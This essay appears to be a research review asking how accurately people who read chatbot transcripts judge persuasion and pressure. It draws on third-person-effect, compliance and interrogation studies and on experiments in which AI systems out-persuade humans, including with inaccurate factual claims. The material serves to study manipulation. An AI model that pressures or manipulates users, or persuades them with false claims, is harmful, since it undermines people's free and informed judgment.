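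Dunning also describes a limit to what observers can know. People are aware of their own doubts and hesitation but often hide them, and they tend not to realise that others have them too. This limit matters more when observers judge beliefs than when they judge whether a student bought a daffodil, because a purchase is visible, while a participant who types "good point" to a chatbot may privately be unconvinced.

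There is some evidence that the self-other gap varies mainly with how much people think they themselves are affected. *Third person effects on publication of a holocaust denial advertisement* reports two studies of students' reactions to an advertisement, printed in many American college newspapers in the early 1990s, which claimed that accounts of the Nazi campaign against the Jews were exaggerated. Jewish students had larger gaps than other students and were less willing to see the advertisement published. Both differences depended mainly on how much students thought the advertisement affected themselves, rather than on how much they thought it affected others. Nobody compared these ratings with a measured change, so the finding doesn't show that the self-ratings were wrong, but it does mean that researchers shouldn't assume a large gap comes from an unusual rating for others.

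### How strong the evidence for participant error is

The evidence that people underestimate their own change is weaker than it appears from the significance tests in the 2004 paper. In the fossil-fuel studies, Douglas and Sutton tested participants' estimates against the measured change. The degrees of freedom they report match the size of the experimental group alone, so they appear to have treated the measured change as an exact number. But it depends on the average of a control group of fewer than fifty people, which would have been somewhat different with another sample.

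Since participant error equals baseline minus recalled attitude, a fairer test compares readers' recalled attitudes with the control group's attitudes. In the study of the message for fossil fuels, these averaged 2.24 and 1.91 respectively, a difference that Douglas and Sutton also report and call marginal (p = .07). In the study of the message against fossil fuels, the averages were 5.85 and 5.63, which did not differ significantly according to their table. So neither study alone establishes participant error, though both differences are in the expected direction.

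The gun-control study doesn't have this problem, because it compared each student's memory with that student's earlier answers. The error in memory was 3.67 times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. But Douglas and Sutton trust this study's wording least. For the wording to explain the whole result, students' views would have had to move 0.37 points towards guns in a week before they read the article, and then only 0.07 points after reading it. That seems unlikely, but the study had no control group that could rule it out.

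The case that people underrate their own change is still fairly good when combined with the older research on memory. Participants erred in the same direction each time the researchers checked, and the error has a known mechanism. The size of the error is much less certain.

### How strong the evidence for observers' accuracy is

The claim that observers are right rests on a failure to find an error, and small studies often miss errors that exist. In the gun-control study, the observers' error of −0.12 was 0.61 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.5, which would mean the observers noticed none of the measured change, to +0.3, which would mean they overestimated it by more than half.

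To show that observers were more accurate than participants, the two errors must differ significantly from each other. It isn't enough that one error was significant and the other was not. The difference between the errors is the self-other gap of 0.26, which Douglas and Sutton report as significant on a one-tailed test, meaning one that counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference either way, gives a p-value of about .065, just above the usual threshold of .05. The gap in the study of the message for fossil fuels would also miss the threshold, with a two-tailed p-value of about .08. A one-tailed test is defensible here because so many earlier studies had found a gap in this direction, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

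Noisy ratings add to the uncertainty. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, with 1 as the maximum. In the gun-control study, it was .77 or higher for students' ratings of their own attitudes, but only .50 for their ratings of classmates' current attitudes. Such noise makes real errors by observers harder to detect, so observers are more likely to appear accurate.

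The figure of 0.33 for classmates also depends on memory. Students put the class at 3.75 in the first session and at 3.79 a week later, after the article. If the researchers had compared these two guesses, the change attributed to classmates would have been only 0.04 and the observer error −0.41, slightly worse than the participants' own. The estimate came close to the truth only because students revised their idea of where the class had started. The fossil-fuel studies are more reassuring on this point. In the study of the message for fossil fuels, the control group's guess about classmates and the readers' recalled guess were both 2.41, so either method gives 0.54.

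Asking people how much a message influences someone may not measure the same thing as subtracting attitude ratings before the message from ratings after it. Douglas and Sutton also asked people directly how much the message would influence themselves and others. On average, people again said that others would be more influenced. But individuals with a large gap between self and others on the direct question did not reliably have a large gap on the attitude items. The two gaps correlated at −.06 in the gun-control study, .40 with the message for fossil fuels and .05 with the message against them. An observer's answer to "how much did this influence her?" is therefore a poor guide to how the same observer would rate her position before and after the message.

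These results do not support the view that observers overrate influence. Observers in the gun-control study underestimated it by either calculation, and any overestimate in the fossil-fuel studies was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the studies' samples were too small to rule out a moderate overestimate.

### Who the observers were

The observers in these studies may have been more accurate than transcript readers because they had read the message themselves and it had changed their own attitudes. Pronin cites research in which people estimate what others think by starting from their own thoughts and adjusting. Students whose views of guns had softened could have projected their new attitude onto the class without realizing it had changed. Someone reading a transcript of a chatbot talking to another person may be unmoved, especially if the arguments were tailored to the other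 person's job or family, and may then underestimate their effect.

Douglas and Sutton also asked people to judge a group, never a single person, whereas a verdict of manipulation usually concerns a single conversation. The average of many guesses about a group can be close to the truth even if nobody can tell which members changed their minds. Suppose one participant moved 30 points and another didn't move at all, and an observer estimates 15 for each. The observer's average error is zero, but the estimates don't show which participant moved.

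Estimates also depend on how similar people believe the "others" are to themselves. Duck, Hogg and Terry (1998), in *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility*, showed 121 Australian students six television advertisements for products such as chewing gum and breakfast cereal. The researchers told some students that the other people in the study shared their tastes, and told the rest that the others had different tastes. The self-other gap was larger when students believed the others had different tastes. The taste questionnaire covered preferences such as realistic or abstract paintings, which give little reason to think someone will be more easily persuaded to buy chewing gum. If a detail like that can shift the gap, observers may be accurate about people they see as similar to themselves but less so about people they see as different.

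## The view that observers underrate the pressure on others

Suppose the woman in the opening case had objected to the closure four times, the chatbot had returned to the subject each time, and she had finally typed "fine, you're right". An observer might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the chatbot convinced her and that she could easily have kept saying no. Several lines of psychological research suggest that observers underestimate how hard a situation is to resist. If that holds for transcripts, observers will judge some conversations acceptable that they would call manipulative if they knew what it was like to be in them.

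Pressure here means anything that makes refusing awkward or disadvantageous, as opposed to a reason to change one's mind. People can give in to pressure without believing anything new, so an observer who underrates the pressure may not have underestimated how much their beliefs changed.

### Taking people at their word

Correspondence bias is the tendency to read people's behaviour as a sign of their character or beliefs and to give too little weight to their situation. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students a short essay that either defended or criticised Castro's Cuba. They told the students that it came from a political science exam, in which the question had either assigned the writer a side or let him choose. The students then answered ten questions about Cuba as they thought the writer honestly would. Their answers gave a score from 10 (extreme opposition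 to Castro) to 70 (extreme support).

When the writer had supposedly chosen his side, students rated the defender's support for Castro at 59.6 and the critic's at 17.4. An assigned essay is much weaker evidence of its writer's opinions, yet when the side was assigned, students still rated the defender's support at 44.1 and the critic's at 22.9.

Jones and Harris repeated the experiment with a speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. In a third experiment, students heard a recording of a northern or southern speaker arguing for or against racial segregation, with a list of ready-made arguments to draw on. The table shows how far apart students placed the speakers on the two sides. The segregation scale was longer, so only the percentages can be compared across all rows.

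| Speech or essay | Gap when the speaker chose a side | Gap when the side was assigned | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

People can recognise a constraint and still not fully allow for it. Knowing about the assignment removed only about half of the gap, although students in the debate experiment who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students first had to write an assigned speech of their own, but this had no systematic effect on their estimates.

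It is less clear how much the students should have allowed for the pressure on the writers. The writers still chose how to argue, and someone who argues well for Castro may be more likely to sympathise with him. Jones and Harris considered this objection and still concluded that observers treat a performance as more informative than a rational analysis would. Students also varied widely, from taking the assigned defence of Castro nearly at face value to almost ignoring it.

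This bias could lead someone reading a transcript to overestimate how much a person's beliefs changed and to miss the pressure on them. Suppose the woman typed "you're right" to end the argument, and her private rating had risen only from 40 to 45. An observer who takes her at her word might think it had risen to 60. Because she seems sincerely convinced, the observer would also see little sign that the chatbot wore her down, and would judge the conversation acceptable.

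### How often people say yes

People also underestimate how readily others agree to a direct request. In the first three studies of *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns) found that people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to help when asked. By the time Bohns reviewed this research in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers with various requests and had underestimated compliance by an average of 48%.

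*Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) reports a typical result. Students predicted that, on average, 5.08 out of 10 strangers on campus would fill in a questionnaire for them. When the students asked, an average of 7.15 agreed.

Bohns's explanation is that refusing is awkward. It can imply that something is wrong with the person asking, and it feels bad to let someone down. Requesters don't feel this awkwardness, so they assume that others can easily say no. Flynn and Lake produced the error just by having people take the perspective of either the person who needs help or the person who might give it.

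Kindness is another possible explanation. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, point out that people tend to assume others act out of self-interest, which could lead them to underestimate how much others want to help. In a study consistent with this, participants asked strangers to deface a library book. According to the Association for Psychological Science, strangers were just as likely to do it for nothing as for a dollar, but requesters predicted compliance much more accurately when they could offer the dollar, apparently because they thought people need a selfish reason to agree.

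To judge whether people were manipulated, observers need to know whether they complied because they felt pressured or because they were glad to help. Compliance rates alone can't show this, so researchers also have to ask the people who complied how free they felt to refuse.

### The unlocked phone

Roseanna Sommers and Bohns did so in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). In two laboratory studies, an experimenter asked 209 participants to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could search them while the participants waited in another room. Another 194 people came to the laboratory and only predicted whether a reasonable person would agree. The compliance rates and predictions below come from a summary by EFF, a digital rights organisation:

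| | Participants who handed over their phone | Forecasters who said a reasonable person would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 97% | 86% |
| Study 2 | 90% | 88% |

Participants who had faced the request also reported feeling significantly less free to refuse than forecasters thought they would feel in the same situation, a difference that kindness alone doesn't explain.

In the second study, the experimenter told participants that they had the right to refuse. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make them feel freer, and the gap between participants and forecasters remained. A newspaper article by Sommers and Bohns, reposted by Low (2019), adds that the notice did change what people thought would happen if they refused. They understood the information, but it did not make refusing feel easier.

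Even if forecasters heard "would a reasonable person agree?" as a question about what a sensible person ought to do, that can't account for the whole error. According to the same article, only 28% of people said that they themselves would hand over their phone. Forecasters in the phone studies underestimated how strongly the situation would affect anyone, including themselves, whereas in the third-person effect people think others are more easily influenced than they are.

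Self-justification may bias the freedom ratings. Someone who has just let a stranger look through her phone may prefer to think that she had little choice, and so report less freedom than she felt at the time. Forecasters have no such motive, so this could explain some of the gap, but the compliance figures don't depend on what anyone said afterwards.

Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, extended the finding to other groups of people and other requests, such as asking to read the search history on someone's phone. In one study, forecasters could earn a bonus for guessing the compliance rate accurately, but they still got it wrong. So carelessness is not the main problem, and paying annotators for accuracy might not help much.

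Unlike these forecasters, transcript readers already know that the participant gave in, so they only have to judge how freely she complied. Knowing the outcome might make them suspect more pressure. Correspondence bias suggests that it could also make them suspect less, since an observer may take her agreement as proof that she was willing.

### Camera angles and confessions

The psychologist Daniel Lassiter's experiments on police interrogations come closer to the transcript reader's task, because the observers saw the whole exchange and judged how voluntary the confession was. In the first, which he published with Audrey Irvine in 1986, students watched a mock interrogation about shoplifting that ended in a confession. The three versions differed only in where the camera pointed. Viewers thought the confession was least coerced when the camera showed the suspect, more coerced when it showed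 both people equally, and most coerced when it showed the detective. Only eight students watched each version, but larger experiments have found the same result.

In *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (2002), Lassiter, Geers and colleagues tested it with a re-enactment, about three hours long, of the trial of Bradley Page, a student whose confession had led to his conviction for killing his girlfriend. According to a psychologist who listened to tapes of the interrogation, detectives falsely told Page that someone had seen him near the grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. They then suggested that he imagine how he might have killed her. Page was astonished to learn that they considered the result a confession.

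Among 205 mock jurors, 31% called the confession voluntary when the camera focused on Page, compared with 16% when it showed both men. The conviction rates were similar, at 31% and 15%. A judge's explicit warning about the camera angle did not remove the effect. In a second experiment with 42 adults, focusing the camera on the interrogator lowered the conviction rate by 35 percentage points compared with showing the interrogator and suspect equally.

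Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the bias either. The blog Grits for Breakfast (2007) describes a study in which 21 judges and 24 law-enforcement officers judged a confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect.

These results fit an account that Pronin takes from the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett, in which observers attend to the person who acts, while that person attends to the situation. If a job candidate arrives late, the interviewer sees an irresponsible person, while the candidate thinks of the traffic. Pointing the camera at the interrogator shows viewers what the suspect was facing.

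That doesn't prove that viewers become more accurate, because nobody knows for certain whether Page was guilty. Lassiter and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment based on the case of Peter Reilly, whose conviction for killing his mother was overturned after new evidence showed that he could not have done it. Viewers who saw the interrogator were again less likely to call the confession voluntary or the defendant guilty, and because Reilly was innocent, their judgments of guilt were more accurate. But when a confession is false and the pressure intense, anything that makes viewers more suspicious of the confession will seem to improve their accuracy. Lassiter and colleagues leave open whether the same camera angle would mislead viewers when a guilty person confesses or the interrogator applies no undue pressure.

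Some of Lassiter's participants read a transcript instead of watching a video. In the 1986 experiment, their judgments were most like those of people who saw the detective, and in later experiments they matched those of people who saw both men. Transcript readers therefore didn't share the strong tendency of people who watched only the suspect to see a confession as voluntary. This makes some sense if the bias begins in visual perception, as three further experiments in *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) suggest. However, agreeing with people who saw both men doesn't make transcript readers correct, because they could still underrate pressure that neither format conveys.

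### Messages and pressure

Gunther and Thorson's results suggest that people overrate the influence of advertisements on others, so it seems odd that they should underrate the influence of a simple request. They may overrate the effect of messages, such as arguments and advertisements, but underrate the pressure of dealing with someone face to face, which includes awkwardness, authority and persistence. An observer can see a message and imagine it persuading a weak-minded person, but the discomfort of saying no is harder to see.

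Roghanizad and Bohns came closest to testing this idea by comparing requests made in person with the same requests made by email. In their first experiment, students asked people to fill in a questionnaire. In the second, people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar were asked to check a document for grammatical mistakes without pay.

| Request | Predicted to agree | Agreed |
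|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 5.08 of 10 | 7.15 of 10 |
| Questionnaire, by email | 5.53 of 10 | 0.21 of 10 |
| Free editing, in person | 4.43 of 7 | 5.43 of 7 |
| Free editing, by email | 4.10 of 7 | 2.43 of 7 |

Requesters underestimated compliance in person and overestimated it by email, as the reconciliation predicts. The result for emailed questionnaires may be extreme because many people never read the message. The editing experiment largely avoids this problem because it counted only people who had taken up the paid questionnaire. Just 44 people did so by email, so the researchers resampled their answers to simulate the full group of 210. The original data led to the same conclusions. Flynn and Lake similarly found that participants overestimated how many people would help in response to a look or to a written request on a questionnaire.

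However, the requesters were asking for a favour, such as editing a document, rather than using an argument to change someone's beliefs. The mechanism also does not fully match the reconciliation. Requesters correctly expected that people would find it more uncomfortable to refuse in person than by email. But they expected no significant difference in trust, when people actually trusted requesters more in person (an average rating of 5.66) than by email (4.37). The experimenters' analysis attributed the prediction errors to this misjudgment of trust and of the empathy that comes with it.

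Other evidence contradicts the claim that observers underrate pressure in general. Dunning's students underestimated by only 5 percentage points how much being in a group would discourage others from helping. The observers in Pronin's voting experiment noticed party influence that the voters themselves missed, and Pronin notes that people generally see others as conformists and themselves as exceptions. Perhaps crowd pressure is easier to spot because it is a familiar idea that people follow the crowd, while few people think about how awkward it is to refuse a polite request. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

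The other half of the reconciliation, that people overrate messages, is also doubtful. Douglas and Sutton's observers were roughly accurate about the effect of written arguments, so the claim rests largely on Gunther's disputed comparisons and on the emailed requests.

A simpler explanation fits Roghanizad and Bohns's numbers at least as well. People may always guess somewhere near the middle, which would lead them to overrate weak influences and underrate strong ones, whether the influence comes from a message or from pressure. Requesters in the study gave almost the same predictions for both channels, while actual compliance with the questionnaire request ranged from 2% to 72%. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of the pair's later experiments, participants again expected small differences or none between asking in person and through other channels, but the real differences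 were large.

The two accounts make different predictions about a strong argument delivered without pressure. If people overrate the influence of messages in general, observers will overestimate the argument's effect, but if their guesses merely vary too little with the strength of an influence, they will underestimate it. This matters for chatbots because some of them may persuade people a great deal by argument alone.

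### Which parts of a chatbot conversation resemble pressure

A conversation with a chatbot has features of both. The arguments are written, usually with no face or voice, and the participant can close the window without offending anyone. But the conversation is also live and addressed to her personally, and the chatbot can ask again as often as its designers allow.

*People are more likely to promise to help you if you ask*, a blog post from the London School of Economics, describes an experiment that bears on whether live text is more like an email or a conversation in person. People promised to help 78% of the time when asked by live chat, compared with 85% by phone, 67% by email at the office and 53% by email at home. Whether the exchange was live seemed to matter more than whether it was spoken or written. So a chatbot may put more pressure on people than the email experiments suggest,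 although the requests in this experiment came from humans.

People kept only 36% of the promises they made by live chat. The rates for other channels were as high as 51% but did not differ significantly from the chat rate. Agreement in a chat can therefore be a poor sign of what someone will do later, and an observer who takes a typed "yes" as firm conviction is likely to be wrong fairly often.

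Newark and colleagues suspected that people asking for help wrongly assume that someone who has refused once will refuse again. If refusing a second time feels even more awkward, repeated requests could wear people down in a way that an outsider doesn't expect, because someone reading a transcript can count the requests but doesn't have to answer them.

| Feature | Resembles | Tested with human persuaders | Inference about chatbots |
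|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments | A message | Observers' estimates were too high in some experiments and about right in others | Observers may overrate the effect, or judge it correctly |
| No face or voice | A message | People trusted emailed requests less and agreed to them less often | Pressure is weaker than in person, unless the user already trusts the chatbot |
| Live exchange | Pressure | People promised help more often by live chat than by email | A chatbot is harder to brush off than an email |
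| Repeated requests | Pressure | Refusing even one request in person is harder than requesters think | Observers may underrate the effect of persistence |
| Air of authority | Pressure | Most people handed their phones to a researcher, but the studies did not isolate the effect of authority | Users may defer to a confident chatbot more than observers expect |
| Reminders that the user is free to decide | Relief from pressure | Telling people they could refuse did not make them feel freer | A reminder may reassure the observer more than the participant |

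Everything in the last column depends on whether people find it awkward to refuse a machine. Refusing a person is uncomfortable partly because of what the refusal implies about them and because it lets them down. A participant who thinks of the chatbot as a tool may have neither concern, in which case an observer who sees little pressure will be right. A participant who has confided in it for months may have both, though the transcript of a single conversation may look the same.

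## Whether the finding carries over to AI persuaders and to one identified person

In most of the research described so far, people judged how mass media or other humans influence a group, such as their classmates or the public. A transcript reader instead judges how an AI system influenced one person, whose words the reader can see. People may expect a chatbot to have more or less influence than a newspaper, and its actual influence may differ too. They may also find it harder to see a particular woman with opinions about traffic as gullible than to see "people in general" that way.

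### What people say about AI, themselves and others

Researchers have found self-other gaps in beliefs about AI, though not all of them concern being influenced. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 people across the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents expected to benefit from it more than other people would, and thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently.

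People who think others use ChatGPT less critically than they do probably also think it can mislead others more easily, but benefiting from ChatGPT and using it skillfully are different from being persuaded by it. The perceived gap in skill depended on how much respondents believed they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. Some of the gap is probably overconfidence, because actual knowledge should also have mattered if the gap reflected real differences in ability.

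*Exploring the Antecedents of Risk Perception toward Generative AI* (曾, 李 and 吳) analysed answers from 974 people in a 2024 internet survey in Taiwan. Generation X, millennial and Generation Z respondents all thought that the risks of AI affected others more than themselves. The size of this gap was not related to how much people used ChatGPT. People with higher AI literacy had smaller gaps, but only in Generation X. Risk covers more than persuasion, so someone may feel safer than others for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

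People are less confident that they are immune to misinformation when AI wrote it. In Fu and Li's *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026), the 726 questionnaire respondents recognised that such misinformation could easily influence them too. Participants in a three-country study, *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, also acknowledged that AI-generated content could deceive them, but they still showed a self-other gap, considering others more vulnerable.

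In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) gave each of 497 Taiwanese adults a false health message to read, written by either GPT-4 or a human. They recruited participants through university courses, social media advertisements and community groups. After reading the message, participants rated how much it affected them and how much it would affect the general public, on 7-point scales.

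The gap was larger among people who rated themselves highly on AI literacy, critical thinking and the ability to verify information, and smaller among people who found the message hard to judge. Chen and Chiu think this is because people who struggle with a message realise they are vulnerable too. They predict that the gap will shrink, at least among people who know a lot about AI, as AI text becomes harder to judge.

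Participants also tried to tell AI-written messages from human ones and were right 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hardly anyone can have been very good at this, so many of those who thought they could spot an AI fabrication that would fool others were probably wrong. But recognising who wrote a message is a different task from estimating how much it changes someone's mind.

In a second experiment, with 378 people, Chen and Chiu gave some participants a 15- to 20-minute lesson on how AI works, on fact-checking or on recognising emotional manipulation. All three lessons reduced the self-other gap, by between 0.38 and 0.52 points. People who call themselves AI-literate, however, have larger gaps. The two results are consistent if rating oneself as literate is mostly a sign of confidence, as the American survey also suggests.

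The four studies that looked at what people wanted done about AI got different answers:

| Study | Relation to regulation and other responses |
|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | People with a larger gap in skill supported government regulation less. People with larger gaps in skill or in expected influence supported AI literacy programmes more. |
| 曾 and colleagues | The gap did not predict support for regulation in any generation. |
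| Fu and Li | People who expected more influence, on themselves or on others, were more inclined to take corrective action. There was no significant relation with restrictive action. |
| Chen and Chiu | People with a larger gap were more in favour of compulsory labels on AI content and of media literacy lessons, but had less confidence that the lessons work. |

So a gap about AI does not reliably go with a wish to restrict it, whereas a gap about pornography or cigarette advertising often does go with a wish to restrict them. People who think they handle ChatGPT better than others may prefer that others learn to use it, perhaps because regulation would also restrict their own use. But these are correlations, and the studies measured different kinds of gap.

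None of the four studies compared people's ratings with a measured change in belief, so they can't show which ratings were wrong. None had respondents rate how much a chatbot that argued with people would change the respondents' own minds and other people's. Chen and Chiu came closest, but their participants read a single message and couldn't argue back.

### How far a conversation with an AI system moves people

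Even if people think about AI exactly as they think about advertising, their judgments of its influence could be more or less accurate, because accuracy also depends on how much AI actually persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

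In the first two experiments, AI systems moved participants 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Randomly recruited members of the public moved them 4.7 points further, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points further. The debaters had done an average of eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved participants 6.9 points further.

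*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that earlier chatbots were only about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a human making the case, which is longer than most campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

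Suppose an observer has a fixed idea of how persuadable people are and always guesses that a message or conversation moved someone by 8 points. The table compares this guess with an invented figure for a weak advertisement and with the averages Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

| Attempt at persuasion | Average shift | Observer error with a guess of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak advertisement (invented figure) | 1 | +7 |
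| Conversation with a member of the public | 4.7 | +3.3 |
| Conversation with an elite debater | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| Conversation with an AI system | 13.9 | −5.9 |

This observer's answers would support Gunther's conclusion in a study of advertisements and contradict it in a study of chatbots, even though she hadn't changed her mind. So a finding that people overrate the influence of mass media does not by itself show that they will overrate the influence of a persuasive AI system. The finding would carry over only if people's estimates rose from mass media to AI by at least as much as the true effect did.

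McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people judge effects on others largely by exposure, and they might judge AI persuasion the same way, since a conversation with an AI system contains a lot of argument. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, they made about 12, and their effect fell by 4.2 points. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. An observer who assumed that more information means more persuasion would have ranked these conditions almost correctly, but might still have misjudged how many points participants moved.

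Checking the claims would not have helped her much, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seem to have been largely unable to tell them apart, since their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. An observer who finds that a statistic is wrong and concludes that it can't have persuaded anyone will underestimate its effect.

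#### Changing sides and changing back

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. This result is compatible with an effect of 13.9 points, though it sounds much more dramatic. The woman in the opening case went from opposing the closure to supporting it by moving only 15 points, from 40 to 55. An observer who learns that she changed sides may imagine a far larger movement.

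The 48% also includes people who would have changed sides without any persuasion, since someone who answers 48 may answer 52 fifteen minutes later. The comparison with human persuaders is more informative because people were randomly assigned to persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the share of opponents who changed sides was 16.5 percentage points higher with AI systems than with humans, a difference of about one opponent in six.

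Much of the change did not last. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An observer who guessed that the AI systems had an effect of 8 points would have been about 5 points too low on the day of the conversation and about 6 points too high at the follow-up. If researchers ask observers how much a conversation "influenced" someone, some may estimate the immediate change and others the lasting change.

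The effects on behaviour also faded. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and talking with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. Some months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable.

These participants had agreed to take part and were paid to concentrate for a quarter of an hour. Someone who comes across a campaign chatbot in daily life can ignore it or leave after one message, so its average effect is likely to be smaller. Observers who read conversations from ordinary use can't assume that the participant moved 14 points.

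#### What the observer knows about the chatbot

Observers often know that a chatbot was trying to persuade, for instance because they were asked to look for manipulation, while the participant may not have known. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) shows how much this knowledge can matter. All participants in the relevant comparison saw a card with information about the chatbot, and for some the card also disclosed its persuasive intent and practices. The added disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policy issues.

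An observer who judges a conversation by imagining her own reaction may therefore underestimate how much it influenced someone who didn't have this warning. She sees each argument as part of an effort to persuade, while the participant may have taken it as help.

Noticing a slant on one's own may offer less protection. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which participants moved towards the political leaning of the chatbot they talked with. About half of those who had talked with a biased chatbot correctly called it biased afterwards, but it had influenced them just as much as it had influenced those who didn't notice. They may have noticed too late. Noticing also wasn't randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in some way that offset its benefit. In the transparency experiment, by contrast, participants were randomly assigned to see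 the additional information or not.

Gunther's idea is that observers overestimate influence because they assume that others miss a persuader's slant. That assumption leads to an overestimate only if noticing the slant weakens its effect. In the experiment with biased chatbots, noticing the slant apparently didn't weaken its effect, so an observer who misjudged who noticed it could still have judged correctly who was influenced.

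Observers may also expect people to discount arguments from a machine. In the 2025 *Framework* experiments, whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI or as a human made no detectable difference. Similarly, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conversations about conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas weakened people's beliefs whether they thought their partner was a machine or a person. Observers who lower their estimates because the persuader was a chatbot are therefore probably making a mistake.

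### From "other people" to one person

The word "others" in a survey doesn't specify whom respondents should picture. According to Duck and colleagues, they may picture a stereotype, such as a couch potato who believes whatever is on television. Duck and colleagues review studies in which the self-other gap grew as the "others" became more remote, for example from fellow Stanford students to Californians and then to the general public. Researchers call this the effect of social distance.

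Similarly, Perloff and Fetzer found in 1986 that people considered themselves less likely than the average person to suffer bad events, but not less likely than a sibling, a close friend or a parent. Alicke and colleagues reported in 1995 that the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above average on good qualities, shrinks when they compare themselves with a specific person.

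Unlike the average person, a sibling or friend is both a specific person and someone one likes. Perloff and Fetzer thought that both might matter, because people may extend their flattering view of themselves to those close to them, and because facts about a specific person are harder to distort. The participant in a transcript is specific but not close. If specificity is enough to reduce the gap between self and others, observers should regard her as less persuadable than the public, but if the reduction requires affection, they may treat her like any other stranger. Duck and Mullin found in 1995 that the third-person perception was larger for vague others than for specific ones, and larger for distant others than for close ones, which suggests that specificity accounts for part of the reduction.

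A rating of a group also combines how many people a message sways with how far it sways them. Someone who thinks an advertisement has a strong effect on one viewer in five and none on the rest might rate its influence on the public as "somewhat". That answer makes little sense for the woman in the transcript, who would have been either strongly affected or not affected at all. The observer has to decide which, and will look for signs in what she wrote. Surveys about "others" never required this judgment, so they offer little guidance on how well people make it.

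#### Similarity

A transcript can show whether the participant resembles the observer, for instance in job, writing style or opinion on the subject. Duck and colleagues collected two ratings on scales from 1 to 9, and looking at each separately helps show what the larger gap for people with different tastes means for observers.

| Experiment and advertisement | Tastes of the others | Influence on oneself | Influence on others | Gap |
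|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, average of six advertisements | Similar | 4.81 | 4.94 | 0.13 |
| First, average of six advertisements | Different | 4.49 | 4.94 | 0.45 |
| First, least-liked advertisement | Similar | 3.16 | 3.90 | 0.74 |
| First, least-liked advertisement | Different | 2.10 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Second, least-liked product advertisement | Similar | 2.02 | 2.58 | 0.56 |
| Second, least-liked product advertisement | Different | 1.96 | 3.45 | 1.49 |
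| Second, least-liked public service advertisement | Similar | 2.33 | 2.75 | 0.42 |
| Second, least-liked public service advertisement | Different | 2.43 | 3.49 | 1.06 |

In the first experiment, students gave others the same average rating whether or not they shared the students' tastes. The gap between students' ratings of themselves and of others grew because students who compared themselves with dissimilar people rated themselves as less influenced. In the second experiment, with 102 students, students' ratings of themselves hardly changed, but they rated dissimilar people as more influenced.

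A transcript reader rates only the participant, so a change in how readers see themselves would not affect the estimate. If the first experiment is the better guide, similarity won't affect observers' estimates. If the second is, observers will rate the influence of the same message nearly a point higher on a 9-point scale when the participant is unlike them. The people being judged in the first experiment belonged to "blue" and "green" groups, which the researchers had supposedly formed by testing how people see colours. In the second they were university students or people outside the university, whom those making the judgments could picture more easily. The second experiment is therefore probably closer to reading the words of an actual person, but neither experiment measured how much anyone was actually influenced.

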